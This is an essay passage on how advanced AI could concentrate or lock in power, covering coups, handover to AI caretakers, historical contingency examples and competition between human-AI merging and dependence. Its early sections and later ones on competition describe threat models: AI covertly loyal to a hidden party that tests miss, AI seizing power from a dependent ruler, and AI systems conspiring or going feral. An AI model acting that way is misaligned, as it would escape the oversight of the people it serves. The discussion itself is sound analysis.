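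Four cases that weren't chosen at random can't establish a rule, but in each one the outcome depended heavily on who commanded the soldiers. The mayors, the mamluks and the Meiji government's generals commanded them, and the Gulf's ruling families still do, with help from their allies.

### Safer from people, less safe from machines

Soldiers who never disobeyed would therefore be very useful to a ruler. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* (2025), a summary of a longer report, warns that if AI systems loyal to one person replaced soldiers, officials and other workers, a small group could hold power with little support from anyone else. Carvalho's *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025) explores a related scenario in which AI concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions, but treats it as an unlikely extreme.

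Such a group would be safer from mutinies and strikes than any earlier elite, but it would lose the ability to check one subordinate's word against another's. A king who suspected his general could consult a rival general. A ruler whose whole government runs on AI would have nobody to verify its reports independently or carry out his order to shut it down. A reader commenting on the version of *AI-enabled coups* posted on the forum LessWrong argues that a ruler who used AI to seize power would also make it much easier for the AI to take power for itself, because he would have to trust it and could not easily use people to control it.

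Forethought warns that an AI could secretly serve someone other than its apparent master, and that tests might not reveal this. A president who bought his security from an AI company would then be safe only as long as the company's leaders, or whoever had influenced the AI's training, wanted him to be.

Most of today's elite would be outside the small group. One reader of *On Owning Galaxies* quotes a published scenario in which billionaires become trillionaires, but even the richest remain below "the tiny circle of people who actually control the AIs". These trillionaires would have lost their position, and they would keep their wealth only as long as the circle allowed it.

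Forethought's recommended safeguards include requiring AI to follow the law, requiring governments to buy military AI from more than one provider, and preventing any one person from directing enough military AI to stage a coup. It argues that powerful people should support these limits now, before they know which of them would end up in control. Under the same limits, a ruler who already has control would get some protection against a faulty or disloyal AI from human officers and rival suppliers, but he would have to trust people again.

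### A mother nobody can fire

Owners would not need to defend their claims if a benevolent AI looked after everybody. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, is the best-known advocate of something like this. Rogelberg (2025), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*, reports a talk in which Hinton told developers to give AI "maternal instincts". Hinton said a mother and her baby are the only example we have of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one.

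Hinton does not consider this arrangement ideal. BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI* reports that he has called for a ban on developing superintelligence, but thinks more powerful AI is inevitable because it is so useful. He wants companies to stop thinking of AI as an assistant. TechCentral.ie quotes him explaining that you can fire an assistant, but "you can't fire your mother". Its columnist finds the comparison sexist for assuming that self-sacrificing care is naturally female.

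The proposal does address the weakness that ended the samurai's stipends. Butler expected machines to treat people kindly for as long as the machines needed them, but a mother feeds her baby whether or not the baby is useful. If engineers could build that kind of care into a machine, people who contributed nothing would still be safe.

Yet a baby controls very little. It can get fed by crying, but it has no say in where the family lives or how it spends its money. Most mothers also want their children to grow up and leave, whereas the people in Hinton's analogy would stay dependent. Hinton argues that superintelligent mothers would mostly choose to keep their maternal instinct, because they would not want people to die. By the same reasoning, an AI whose caring instinct was slightly wrong, such as one that mistook safety for happiness, would keep that instinct too, and the people in its care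 could not correct it.

People in the AI industry now use the word "handoverism" for the view that humans should, or inevitably will, let AI direct their future. Parekh (2026), in *AI: 'Handoverism'*, reports that the writer Scott Alexander distinguishes this view from the wish to see AI replace humanity. Supporters of handover still put human interests first, but think well-designed AI might serve those interests better than people would, which Alexander finds plausible.

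The biologist and writer Ruxandra Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, objects that it leaves people as "comfortably maintained inhabitants" of a civilisation that others direct. She cannot see what democracy would mean there, or when most of humanity would have agreed to it. Parekh reports her estimate that some version of the view is held by 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community outside the main laboratories, and by a higher share of core staff inside them. The estimate is very rough because it comes from conversations during her first weeks in San Francisco.

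Company leaders now mostly reject handover in public, as Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, did around the end of November. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that it is still reasonable to infer that Amodei supports handover, given his writing and what other Anthropic leaders have said. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, accepts the denial as consistent with Amodei's other statements, but complains that none of the companies has a better plan. The only better alternative he knows of is not to build superintelligent AI.

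Teslo's objection doesn't prove that a caretaker would be worse than the other possibilities. The engineer whose remarks open her essay doesn't want a handover either, but prefers it to everybody dying. Most people have little influence over their civilisation now, but they would have less under a caretaker, because voters could no longer get together and remove a government. The rich and powerful would lose more, since they would have no employees to direct and no ministers to lobby. A former trillionaire and his former cleaner would be equally dependent on the caretaker, and both would live in Bernal's human zoo.

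She also doubts that an AI caretaker would stay kind. *Ruxandra Teslo Warns Superintelligent AI Could Leave People Without Political Agency* (EconoTimes, 2026) summarises her argument that people who had given up oversight could not know whether the AI still cared about their interests. A permanent handover would also lock in later generations. If they came to regret it, they could change it only if the AI agreed.

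## How can we tell whether a historical outcome was an accident?

A permanent handover to AI might depend on something as small as who ran one company in one year, or it might happen regardless of who ran it. Only the first would be an accident, and the two are hard to tell apart even for past events.

It is hard to tell partly because scholars use the word "contingent" in two ways. It can mean that nobody could have predicted the outcome, even with full knowledge of the starting conditions, or that the outcome depended on a particular earlier event. *Contingency and determinism in evolution* (Blount, Lenski and Losos, 2018) traces some of the confusion to the biologist Stephen Jay Gould. In 1989 Gould imagined replaying "life's tape" and doubted that anything like humans would evolve again. Sometimes his replay started from exactly the same conditions, and sometimes from slightly different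 ones.

An outcome can be an accident in one of these two senses but not the other. The last domino in a row falls only because somebody pushed the first, but anyone watching could have predicted it. The moment when a radioactive atom decays is unpredictable, yet as far as physicists know it doesn't depend on anything that happened to the atom before.

Three questions help to show whether something was a historical accident:

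1. Could the event easily have gone otherwise?
2. Would the outcome then have been different?
3. Would the difference have lasted?

On 28 June 1914, Archduke Franz Ferdinand's driver took a wrong turn in Sarajevo and stopped the car near Gavrilo Princip, who shot the archduke. The driver could easily have gone straight on if somebody had told him the route had changed. The effects of the First World War have lasted, but historians still disagree about whether another crisis would have started a similar war within a few years. This kind of question is usually the hardest to answer, because nobody can observe the Europe in which the driver went straight on.

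### Drawing balls from an urn

All three questions have exact answers in a simple game of chance called the Pólya urn. The urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. A player draws a ball at random, puts it back along with another of the same colour, and repeats this indefinitely.

The first draw is equally likely to be red or blue. If it is red, the urn now holds two red balls and one blue, so the chance of drawing red again is 2/3. The chance of two reds in a row is therefore 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3, and the same goes for two blues. One of each, in either order, has a chance of 1/6 + 1/6, which is also 1/3. After any number of draws, every possible number of reds is equally likely.

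| Draws | Balls in the urn | Possible number of red balls | Chance of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 or 2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 4 | 1, 2 or 3 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 5 | 1, 2, 3 or 4 | 1/4 |
| n | n + 2 | 1 to n + 1 | 1/(n + 1) |

The last row follows from the chance of any particular order of k red and n − k blue draws, which is k!(n − k)!/(n + 1)!, where k! means k × (k − 1) × … × 1. Multiplying this by the number of such orders, n!/(k!(n − k)!), gives a chance of 1/(n + 1) of drawing exactly k reds, whatever k is. After a very large number of draws, the share of red balls can therefore settle anywhere between 0 and 1, with equal chances for ranges of equal width.

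The red share does settle, though. Once the urn holds 1,000 balls, the next one can move it by only about a tenth of a percentage point, whereas the first draw moved it from 50 per cent to 67 or 33. If the first ball drawn is red, red has a three in four chance of ending up with the larger share. If the player put each ball back without adding another, the effect of early draws would fade, and about half of all draws would be red in the long run.

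This is path dependence, in which early events shape which later outcomes are possible. Both colours survive in Pólya's version, but usually only one option survives in the markets that the economist W. Brian Arthur studied, because each new user makes a product more attractive to the next. Economists call this effect increasing returns. Arthur argues in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983) that small events in such markets do not always average out and can decide which technology wins.

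Suppose that half of all buyers prefer technology A and half prefer B, that they arrive in random order, and that each technology improves as more people use it. If enough fans of A happen to arrive early, A becomes so good that even the fans of B choose it. From then on nobody buys B, although B might have become the better product with as many users.

To see how strong this effect can be, suppose the chance of drawing a colour from the urn is proportional to the square of its number of balls, so that two reds and one blue give red a chance of 4/5 instead of 2/3. Eventually, every draw will be the same colour. If the first ball drawn is red, there is about a 54 per cent chance that every later ball will be red too.

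Increasing returns don't make every winner an accident. If one technology starts out so much better that every buyer prefers it, it wins whatever order the buyers arrive in.

### The QWERTY keyboard

The most famous real example is the layout of the typewriter keyboard. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) describes how Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, rearranged the keys of his machine because the metal arms that carried the letters kept jamming. Remington began making the typewriter in 1873. At the start of the 1880s, the United States probably had not many more than 5,000 QWERTY machines, and rivals without these arms were appearing. Some of the rivals had the letters DHIATENSOR in the middle row of the keyboard, which can spell more than 70 per cent of English words.

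Yet by the mid-1890s the industry was moving to QWERTY. David attributes this to touch typing, which was first developed on Remington's machines. Employers wanted the keyboard that typists already knew, which gave new typists a reason to learn it. Manufacturers could also change their keys cheaply, while trained typists could not easily change their habits. David concluded that the market had standardised on "the wrong system". His evidence included US Navy experiments from the 1940s, in which retraining typists on a rival layout patented by August Dvorak reportedly paid for itself within ten days.

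Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was worse than the Dvorak keyboard. No library they tried had the Navy's report on its 1944 experiment comparing the two, so they got a copy from an organisation of Dvorak enthusiasts (*Typing Errors*, Reason, 1996). In the report, typists who switched to Dvorak became 75 per cent faster, against 28 per cent for those who retrained on QWERTY. But the study measured the two groups' starting speeds differently, which cut the reported QWERTY gain by almost half. August Dvorak, the keyboard's inventor, owned its patent, was the Navy's leading expert on time and motion, and, according to a later researcher, ran the experiment himself.

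That researcher, Earle Strong, carried out a more careful test for the US government in the 1950s. Ten typists trained four hours a day for more than 25 days before they could type as fast on Dvorak as they had on QWERTY. With further practice, they improved more slowly than a matched group who had stayed with QWERTY. Reason also describes a man who typed 142 words a minute for five minutes in 1889 on a Caligraph, a rival machine with a different layout. So QWERTY did not win merely because its rivals had no fast typists.

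Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, go further and argue that QWERTY was an excellent design for its day. Jams happened mostly when a typist used two neighbouring arms in a row, and Sholes gave neighbouring arms letters that rarely occur together. In a 145,000-word book by Mark Twain, consecutive letters fall on neighbouring arms 146 times with QWERTY, and would do so 2,358 times with Dvorak's layout on the same machine.

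This is good evidence that Sholes knew what he was doing, but it doesn't explain why people still use his layout. A different design replaced typewriters with that mechanism in the early twentieth century, and phones have no moving arms that could jam. Galbraith and Kay mention that the French use AZERTY and the Germans QWERTZ, and that these variants have also lasted for generations. It is hard to believe that French typists need the A where English typists need the Q. The small differences look like accidents that lasted, and they would count as path dependence even if all three layouts were equally good.

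The keyboard therefore supports a weaker claim than David's. Early events can settle a standard for more than a century, but here the wrong choice, if it was wrong, seems to have done very little harm. Liebowitz and Margolis think a much better keyboard would have won, because somebody could have made money by selling it and training people to use it. Some experimental evidence supports this. Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) quotes a 2009 study by the economists Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan, who set up competing products in a laboratory and never saw a market stay with the inferior one. But a switch requires someone who can profit from it and users who are free to leave.

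### Eight charts for the same songs

Researchers can't rerun the 1890s, but they can run a small social experiment several times. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) describes an online music site where 14,341 people, mostly recruited from a website for teenagers, could listen to, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands. Some visitors saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers randomly divided the rest into eight separate "worlds", and these visitors also saw how often earlier visitors in their own world had downloaded each song.

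Every world began with the same songs and no downloads, so any differences had to come from who arrived when and what they happened to choose. The researchers measured a song's quality by its popularity among people who saw no download counts. In the other worlds, popular songs became more popular and unpopular ones less popular, and different songs became hits in different worlds. Both effects were larger in a second experiment, which listed the songs in order of popularity instead of scattering them across a grid.

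*Is Justin Timberlake a Product of Cumulative Advantage?*, an article by Duncan Watts, reports that the song "Lockdown", by 52metro, ranked 26th in quality but came first in one world and 40th in another. A song among the five best had a 50 per cent chance of finishing in the top five. That chance would have been about 10 per cent if quality had made no difference, and 100 per cent if quality had decided everything.

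Salganik and colleagues found that the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost anything could happen to the others. Quality set limits on a song's success, and chance had a large effect within those limits. A follow-up with 12,207 people, *Leading the Herd Astray*, tested the limits by reversing the popularity ranking that participants saw. Most songs then became more or less popular in line with the false ranking, though the very best recovered in the long run.

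These experiments are unusually good evidence on the second question, because the researchers could see what happened when the early choices were different. They don't show much about how long a difference would last, since downloading a song doesn't commit anyone to anything. Real markets have critics and advertising, which probably make people copy one another more, but they also have people whose job is to spot good songs that everyone else has missed.

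### Bacteria with a second food supply

A much longer experiment began in 1988, when the biologist Richard Lenski started twelve populations of the gut bacterium *E. coli* from the same ancestor. Every day, researchers move some of each population into fresh broth. The bacteria live on glucose, which is scarce. The broth also contains plenty of citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't use when oxygen is present. The citrate is there by something of an accident. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018) explain in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* that the recipe dates from 1950, when extra citrate helped with a procedure involving penicillin. Later laboratories kept the recipe, though they didn't need the extra citrate.

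For more than 30,000 generations, none of the twelve populations ate the citrate. By generation 31,500, one had begun to eat it, and its numbers later rose sharply. The other eleven still couldn't eat citrate by generation 80,000, according to The LTEE, the experiment's website.

One explanation was that the population had happened to get an extremely rare mutation, which could have come at any time. The other was that an earlier mutation had made the change possible. Lenski's laboratory had frozen samples of the bacteria every 500 generations, so his team could thaw cells from different dates and let them evolve again. Citrate eaters appeared only rarely in these reruns, and more often from later samples. No strain from before generation 20,000 produced any. The ability to eat citrate had therefore depended on something that had already happened to that population.

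Leon and colleagues partly explained this by putting the first mutation needed for eating citrate into older strains. It seems to have helped the original ancestor by only about 1 per cent, so cells with more useful mutations for living on glucose would have crowded out cells carrying it. The mutation harmed 11 of 23 later strains, five of them by more than 20 per cent. It could succeed only in a strain it didn't harm, at a time when improvements in using glucose had slowed.

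Minnich and Hovde (2025), in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, deny that this was contingency. When they grew another strain of *E. coli*, K12, with citrate as its only food, citrate eaters appeared within 12 to 100 generations. Citrate eaters also appeared after a week or two when they kept the glucose but moved the bacteria weekly instead of daily. Lenski's strain lacks a working copy of a gene that K12 has. They argue that if he had chosen K12, the bacteria in all twelve flasks would probably have evolved to eat citrate quickly.

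Both sides can be right because they hold different things fixed. Whether Lenski's bacteria evolved to eat citrate depended on a rare history, given his strain and daily transfers, but it would have been close to inevitable with a different strain or more pressure to eat citrate. An outcome that depends on luck under weak pressure can become predictable under strong pressure, so it makes little sense to ask whether something was an accident without saying what else could have varied.

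Whether an outcome looks like an accident also depends on how broadly we describe it. All twelve populations became better at living on glucose, so a prediction in 1988 that the bacteria would adapt to their flasks would have been right for every population. Blount and colleagues report that repeated experiments of this kind often produce similar overall fitness through different mutations.

### The abolition of slavery

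Slavery existed in most large farming societies for thousands of years, and today it is illegal almost everywhere. The philosopher William MacAskill argues in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that abolition was far from inevitable. He draws on the historian Christopher Leslie Brown, whose *Moral Capital* (2006) describes how odd the British campaign against slavery was. Many people before then had disliked slavery without trying to end it.

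The campaign grew out of a small religious group, the Quakers. Benjamin Lay, an early agitator, disrupted Quaker meetings in Pennsylvania to shame members who owned slaves. Philadelphia's Quakers turned against slaveholding in 1758, and in 1787 nine Quakers and three Anglicans founded a committee in London to campaign against the slave trade. Parliament banned the British trade in 1807 and passed a law in 1833 to end slavery in most of the empire. Brown thinks that losing the American colonies helped, because it made the British keen to prove their moral worth. It also took the slaveholders of the American South out of the empire, where they could have joined the Caribbean planters in opposing abolition.

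Eric Williams gave the best-known economic explanation for abolition in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944). He argued that profits from slavery had helped to pay for Britain's industrialisation, after which industrialists had little use for the protected sugar colonies and were happy to see them decline. If he was right, abolition would have come even without the Quakers, who mostly made the public case for it.

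The figures count against this theory's claim that the colonies were in decline. Seymour Drescher showed in *Econocide* (1977) that the slave trade was still profitable and the plantations were still growing when Parliament banned the trade. The political scientists Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimated in 1999 that Britain's campaign against the trade cost it nearly 2 per cent of national income a year for sixty years. The government also paid slave owners £20 million in compensation, about 40 per cent of its annual spending, and paid nothing to the people they had enslaved.

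A broader economic argument is that factories need mobile, educated workers, so industrial societies would have dropped slavery sooner or later. This is harder to refute, but some cases fit it poorly. Slaves in the American South were selling for very high prices just before the Civil War. The Netherlands, one of the richest commercial countries in the world, kept slavery in its Caribbean colonies until 1863. In 1944 Nazi Germany had more than seven million foreign workers, most of them there by force, and many worked in modern factories.

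Political explanations weaken MacAskill's argument more, because they suggest several routes to abolition. Enslaved people in Saint-Domingue rebelled in 1791, defeated the French and founded Haiti in 1804. A large revolt in Jamaica at the end of 1831 convinced many people in Britain that slavery could not safely continue. In 1832, parliamentary reform removed many of the seats held by the planters' allies. None of this depended on Benjamin Lay, and rebellions would have continued even if no Quaker had objected to slavery. But rebellion did not guarantee abolition. France abolished slavery in its colonies in 1794, Napoleon restored it in 1802, and it lasted in France's remaining colonies until 1848.

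Countries' decisions to abolish slavery were not separate trials like Lenski's flasks, because Britain used its navy, money and treaties to push other countries into following it. Counting how many countries abolished slavery therefore can't settle whether abolition was an accident.

The date of British abolition passes all three tests fairly well. It depended on a few organisers and a lucky political moment. The date also mattered, because the 1833 law covered about 800,000 enslaved people, and a fifty-year delay would have kept them and their children in slavery. It is far less certain that slavery would still be legal in much of the world without that campaign. MacAskill makes a good case that moral progress was not automatic, but to show that abolition might never have come, he also needs to show that every other route would have failed.

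### Could AI make early outcomes permanent?

Most historical differences fade. If a regime has a 1 per cent chance of falling each year, it has about a 37 per cent chance of lasting a century and about one chance in 23,000 of lasting a thousand years. For even odds of lasting a million years, its yearly risk would have to be about one in 1.4 million, far lower than any human institution has achieved.

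Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022) that advanced AI could bring the risk down that far. Lock-in is a state that has become very hard to leave, whatever caused it. They think an institution run by AI could preserve a detailed set of goals and pursue them for millions of years, perhaps trillions. They claim only that this would be technically possible if people could build AI that reliably did what its designers intended, not that it will happen.

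Human institutions drift because their members die, forget things and change their minds. An AI is a digital file, and a computer can copy a file exactly. Suppose an institution keeps three copies of its goals, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of corruption in a given year, and repairs them every year by majority vote. The vote fails only if at least two copies go wrong at once, a chance of

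3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

or about one in 3,400. With eleven copies, the chance is about one in two billion. The institution could also store the AI systems that first interpreted the goals and consult them whenever a new case came up. AI police and soldiers could stop anybody who tried to change the arrangement, and backups in different places could survive a disaster in any one of them.

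MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) describes other ways in which early differences might become permanent, partly in answer to the view that the effects of present actions will wash out in the long run unless they cause human extinction. A ruler who never aged would remove one of the most common causes of political change. Within a few years of Stalin's and Mao's deaths, for example, their successors reversed many of their policies. People might also choose the next generation's values directly, by designing its minds, or fix their own values so that no argument could change them. Once scientists had discovered nearly everything useful, no new invention would overturn the social order as the steam engine did. And if a distant star system is much easier to defend than to attack, whoever settles it first might keep it permanently.

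The calculation for the copies assumes that their errors are independent. But all eleven copies would share any flaw in the original goals, and the vote would preserve it. An argument or attack that worked on one AI would probably work on the others too. These shared weaknesses make a permanent mistake more likely and a permanent success less likely.

Preserving a text is also easier than preserving what it means in practice. The wording of the American constitution's promise of "equal protection of the laws" hasn't changed since 1868, but courts accepted racial segregation under it for decades before ruling against segregation. Finnveden and colleagues partly answer this problem with the stored interpreters. But an interpreter from the year 2100 might have no sensible opinion about a question from the year 50,000, and somebody would then have to decide what to do.

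Competition is a more practical obstacle, because an institution with rivals may lose a war if it doesn't change to keep up with them. Finnveden and colleagues accept that an institution would need overwhelming power to stay stable permanently, which most of the world's economic and military powers might agree to give it. Governments struggle to agree even on fishing quotas, so they might never agree to this, but a country with a large enough lead in AI might not need their agreement. The people in charge might also not want to bind themselves forever, and could use the same technology to protect regular elections or a right to reverse earlier decisions.

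A permanent outcome is not necessarily an accident. AI might make central control so much easier that every likely history ends in a world government with much the same goals. That government might last for a million years, but it would hardly matter which country founded it. It would matter a great deal if the government copied its founders' particular values and those founders had gained power through a close election or an early technical lead.

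## Which accidents could decide between merging and dependence?

Some writers think accidents will decide very little. If companies and armies compete hard enough, they will end up using whatever works best, and an early lead or an eccentric owner will only change how soon that happens. Merged people could then stay in charge only if they do better than AI working alone, which they probably won't in many kinds of work.

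### The case that competition decides

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) gives the fullest version of this structural view. Natural selection works on anything that varies, passes on its features and spreads faster or slower because of them. AI systems meet these conditions, because companies build many different ones, copy features from one to the next and drop the ones that do badly. Even if nobody wants the result, companies hand AI one decision after another, much as the insurer did with its quotes, because those that hold back lose customers to competitors.

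Hendrycks expects AI to overtake people at every kind of mental work. He conservatively assumes that computer hardware is a million times faster than neurons, so an AI as clever as a person would have the equivalent of 11 days to think for every second the person had. It could also copy itself perfectly and redesign itself in hours, while raising a human to adulthood takes about twenty years.

Hendrycks writes about people and AI, but his argument extends easily to merged people, whose slow biological brains are a disadvantage that rival firms could avoid.

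Emulation would remove the living brain, but Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argues that emulated people would face selection too. Suppose a firm saves a copy of a worker when she is well rested, runs a duplicate for each short job, and deletes the duplicate afterwards. This might multiply her output several times, but only if she doesn't mind being deleted. Workers who did mind would earn less, and the others would outbid them for computing power. Shulman expects the winners to be "superorganisms", groups of related copies that sacrifice themselves for shared aims. A country could ban the practice, but its economy would fall behind those of countries that allowed it. An elite that uploaded itself to stay competitive might have to become something its members would never have chosen.

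If all this is right, whether brain implants go on general sale in 2030 or 2045 makes little difference in the long run. The date would still matter to people alive at the time, just as the date of abolition mattered to enslaved people.

Critics have mostly attacked a different claim of Hendrycks's, that the most successful AI systems will be selfish. In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich compare AI evolution to dog breeding, since people decide which systems to keep and can select for obedience. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) agrees that humans will at first decide which AI lineages get computing power. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that selection for pleasing users makes AI servile rather than domineering. Boudry and Friederich accept, however, that AI would be very dangerous if it "went feral" and reproduced without supervision.

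They may well be right about selfishness, but the structural view doesn't require AI to be selfish. If an obedient AI runs a company better than a merged manager does, the shareholders will choose the AI. Depending on obedient AI would be much better for the elite than depending on selfish AI, but the elite would still be dependent.

### What could hold competition back

Competition has this effect only if competitors exist and are free to use what works, and a single dominant power would have no rivals. Shulman uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's word "singleton" for a world government strong enough to control these pressures, and he thinks emulation would make one easier to build. A government could staff its whole police force with copies of one trusted official and replace each copy before its opinions drifted. Such a force could protect either a liberal constitution or a permanent tyranny.

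Hendrycks prefers a coalition of many AI systems that, with human help, would resist any system that tries to take too much power. He admits that this fails if one system is stronger than all the others combined, or if the systems conspire against people.

Binding agreements could also work. Countries have signed treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and Hendrycks credits such cooperation with preventing many disasters. An agreement on AI would need inspectors trusted by both sides. Shulman suggests joint teams of emulations from each country, regularly reset to an earlier saved state so that they could not carry secrets home. No country can create such teams yet, and the work done in a data centre is harder to inspect than a missile silo.

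A law could reserve certain powers for humans, however good AI became. Hendrycks recommends giving AI systems no rights for several decades, so that people keep their influence over which systems spread. Legal privileges can protect people who do little of the work, as they do for citizens of the Gulf states. But such a law would have to cover every serious competitor, or the first country to repeal it might pull ahead.

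Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, describe how competition itself could favour AI that helps people. AI systems of the same lineage share software and data centres, so one fault can stop them all. If people repair the helpful systems first, helping people gives a lineage a better chance of recovering.

Some invented numbers show how. In an ordinary generation, each AI that works only for itself leaves two copies, while each AI that helps people leaves 1.5, because helping uses up resources. In one generation out of ten, a fault stops the whole lineage, and people restart only the helpful systems. If a share f of the lineage is helpful, it multiplies by 2 − 0.5f in an ordinary generation and by f in a bad one. Its average growth per generation in the long run is

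growth = (2 − 0.5f)^0.9 × f^0.1

A lineage grows fastest when f, the share of its systems that are helpful, is 0.4. It then grows by a factor of about 1.55 per generation, compared with 1.44 when all its systems are helpful. A lineage with no helpful systems dies out at the first fault. But once a lineage can restart about 31 per cent of its selfish systems without human help, the best value of f falls to zero, and helping people no longer helps the lineage grow.

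Lo and Zhao find the same kind of threshold in their fuller model. They also find that people may stop checking which systems deserve repair, because checking takes effort and everyone shares the benefit. Butler thought machines would treat people kindly for as long as the machines needed them. On Lo and Zhao's account, kind treatment also depends on people rewarding the right machines.

The structural view also applies less to merging than to dependence. Even if competition determines who runs companies, it doesn't determine what rich people do to their own brains. An owner whose firm no longer needed him might still want an implant for a better memory or for pleasure. He would then be both merged with machines and dependent on them. Accidents could therefore decide whether the elite merges, even if competition makes it dependent either way.

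An accident could decide between merging and dependence only if events could easily have gone otherwise and the difference is real and lasting. Five possible accidents seem worth testing against these conditions.

### Which technology arrives first

In 2010 it was not obvious that AI would be so far ahead of emulation by now. Shulman cited a technical roadmap whose estimates suggested emulation might be feasible by mid-century. Deep learning, the method behind today's AI, had not yet had its best-known successes. If emulation had come first, the first minds to outthink ordinary people would have been copies of people. This would have favoured merging, at least for those who could afford to be copied.

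Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) concluded in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* that the risk probably depends on the order in which research proceeds. They thought emulation looked safer if it came sooner, because slower computers would make its effects more gradual. They were less sure that it would be safer to scan brains before scientists fully understood them, which would mean more emulations at the start. They also thought computer security mattered a lot, because emulation would be more likely to destabilise relations between countries if hackers could easily steal computing time.

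Much of the advantage of an early start has already gone, because the world now has enormous data centres built for AI. AI's lead over emulation was partly luck. For example, the chips that made deep learning practical came from the video game industry. But AI also had a more dependable advantage. A mediocre AI system can earn money, so each generation helped to pay for the next, while half an emulated brain is worth very little to a customer. If history were rerun many times from 2010, AI would probably stay ahead of emulation most of the time.

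Brain emulation could still arrive before AI surpasses people at most work, but AI's progress makes that less likely every year. AI may also speed up brain mapping, so emulation could follow soon after. The companies with the best AI would then be well placed to sell emulation too, and their customers would have to merge on the companies' terms.

Trying to hurry emulation might even backfire. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* warns that such research could reveal how the brain's algorithms work, and that somebody could use them to build dangerous AI before anyone finished an emulation. Carboncopies' *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* reports a more reassuring conclusion by Randal Koene and Anders Sandberg, that emulation research may not help AI research much, since it is possible to copy something without understanding it.

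Even if emulation came first, its lead might not last. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Shulman, Anna Salamon calls emulation "not a stable resting point", though she thinks it might help people build safe AI. The order of arrival could matter for centuries if emulated people set up a world government or an enforceable treaty before their lead ended, but if they merely got rich, AI would probably overtake them later.

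### Who owns the companies, and what they believe

Elon Musk has changed his mind, or at least his tone, on this subject several times. In August 2014, according to Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man*, he hoped that people were not "just the biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence. In an undated remark collected by organism.earth, he called merging with AI the best case. In January, according to Olson's *Boosting Your Brain With a Chip Carries a Price* (2026), he was still presenting Neuralink as a way for people to keep pace with AI. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's work on superintelligence, wanted to put off having children until such implants could make them more intelligent.

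On 5 October 2026, Musk wrote on X that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". Torres reports that the AI critic Gary Marcus took this to mean Musk was ready to replace people with machines. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) instead describes the post as a new version of an old warning from someone who still worries about safety.

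Two weeks later, in an interview translated in Huxiu's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), Musk said that no individual could stop the AI race and that people could not expect to control something a million times more intelligent than they are. In December, in Huxiu's second *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), he said that people should stay on as a backstop in case digital minds proved fragile. His favourite future was the one in Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, where everyone depends comfortably on friendly AI systems that look after them.

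In a single year, the owner of the best-known implant company spoke in favour of keeping up with AI, passing the future on to it and living under its care. These wishes don't strictly contradict each other, but they make his beliefs a poor basis for a forecast.

In the December interview, Musk also traced the founding of OpenAI to a quarrel. At his birthday party in the Napa Valley, he told Larry Page, a Google co-founder, that the future must include humans as well as machine consciousness. Page called him a "speciesist" for favouring humans. Musk says this was the last straw and he decided to create a counterweight to Google, which then had most of the best AI researchers. He has since fallen out with OpenAI, so he has reasons to tell the story in a way that flatters him.

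If the story is true, the quarrel easily passes the first part of the test, because it might not have happened if Page had been in a better mood. It also had large effects, because OpenAI released ChatGPT and set off a race among its rivals. But Google's researchers had already published the design ChatGPT relied on, and another company would probably have released something similar within a few years. The quarrel may therefore have changed the timing more than the outcome.

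Ownership can also give a few people's beliefs unusual weight. Anthropic filed to go public on 26 October 2026. Fortune reported that month, in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, that a company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single share with 50.1 per cent of the vote on almost everything except board elections. A separate trust elects most of the directors. The founders could easily have chosen an ordinary structure, which would have given outside investors far more influence.

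This control would let the founders turn down a profitable product, such as an AI that ran companies with no people in them, but customers could then buy one from a rival. The founders' views would matter much more if no rival could match Anthropic. Their voting control ends once fewer than three of them have remained in the holding company for 90 days. The values they train into an AI might last longer, particularly if that AI helps train its successors.

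A few owners probably have more influence over merging than over AI. Musk and Altman each co-founded one of the best-funded brain-interface companies. If both lost interest, work on enhancing healthy people might be delayed by years, while many other companies would keep developing AI.

### Regulators and voters

The US Food and Drug Administration rejected Neuralink's first request to test its implant in people, then approved one in May 2023. Medical Design & Development's *Musk Says Neuralink Will Begin 'High-Volume' Production of Brain Implants* reports that the company planned mass production and almost fully automated surgery for 2026. But Neuralink still needs approval to sell the implant, even to people with ALS. Approval to sell it to healthy people would be much harder to get, because they would take the same surgical risks for a smaller and less certain benefit.

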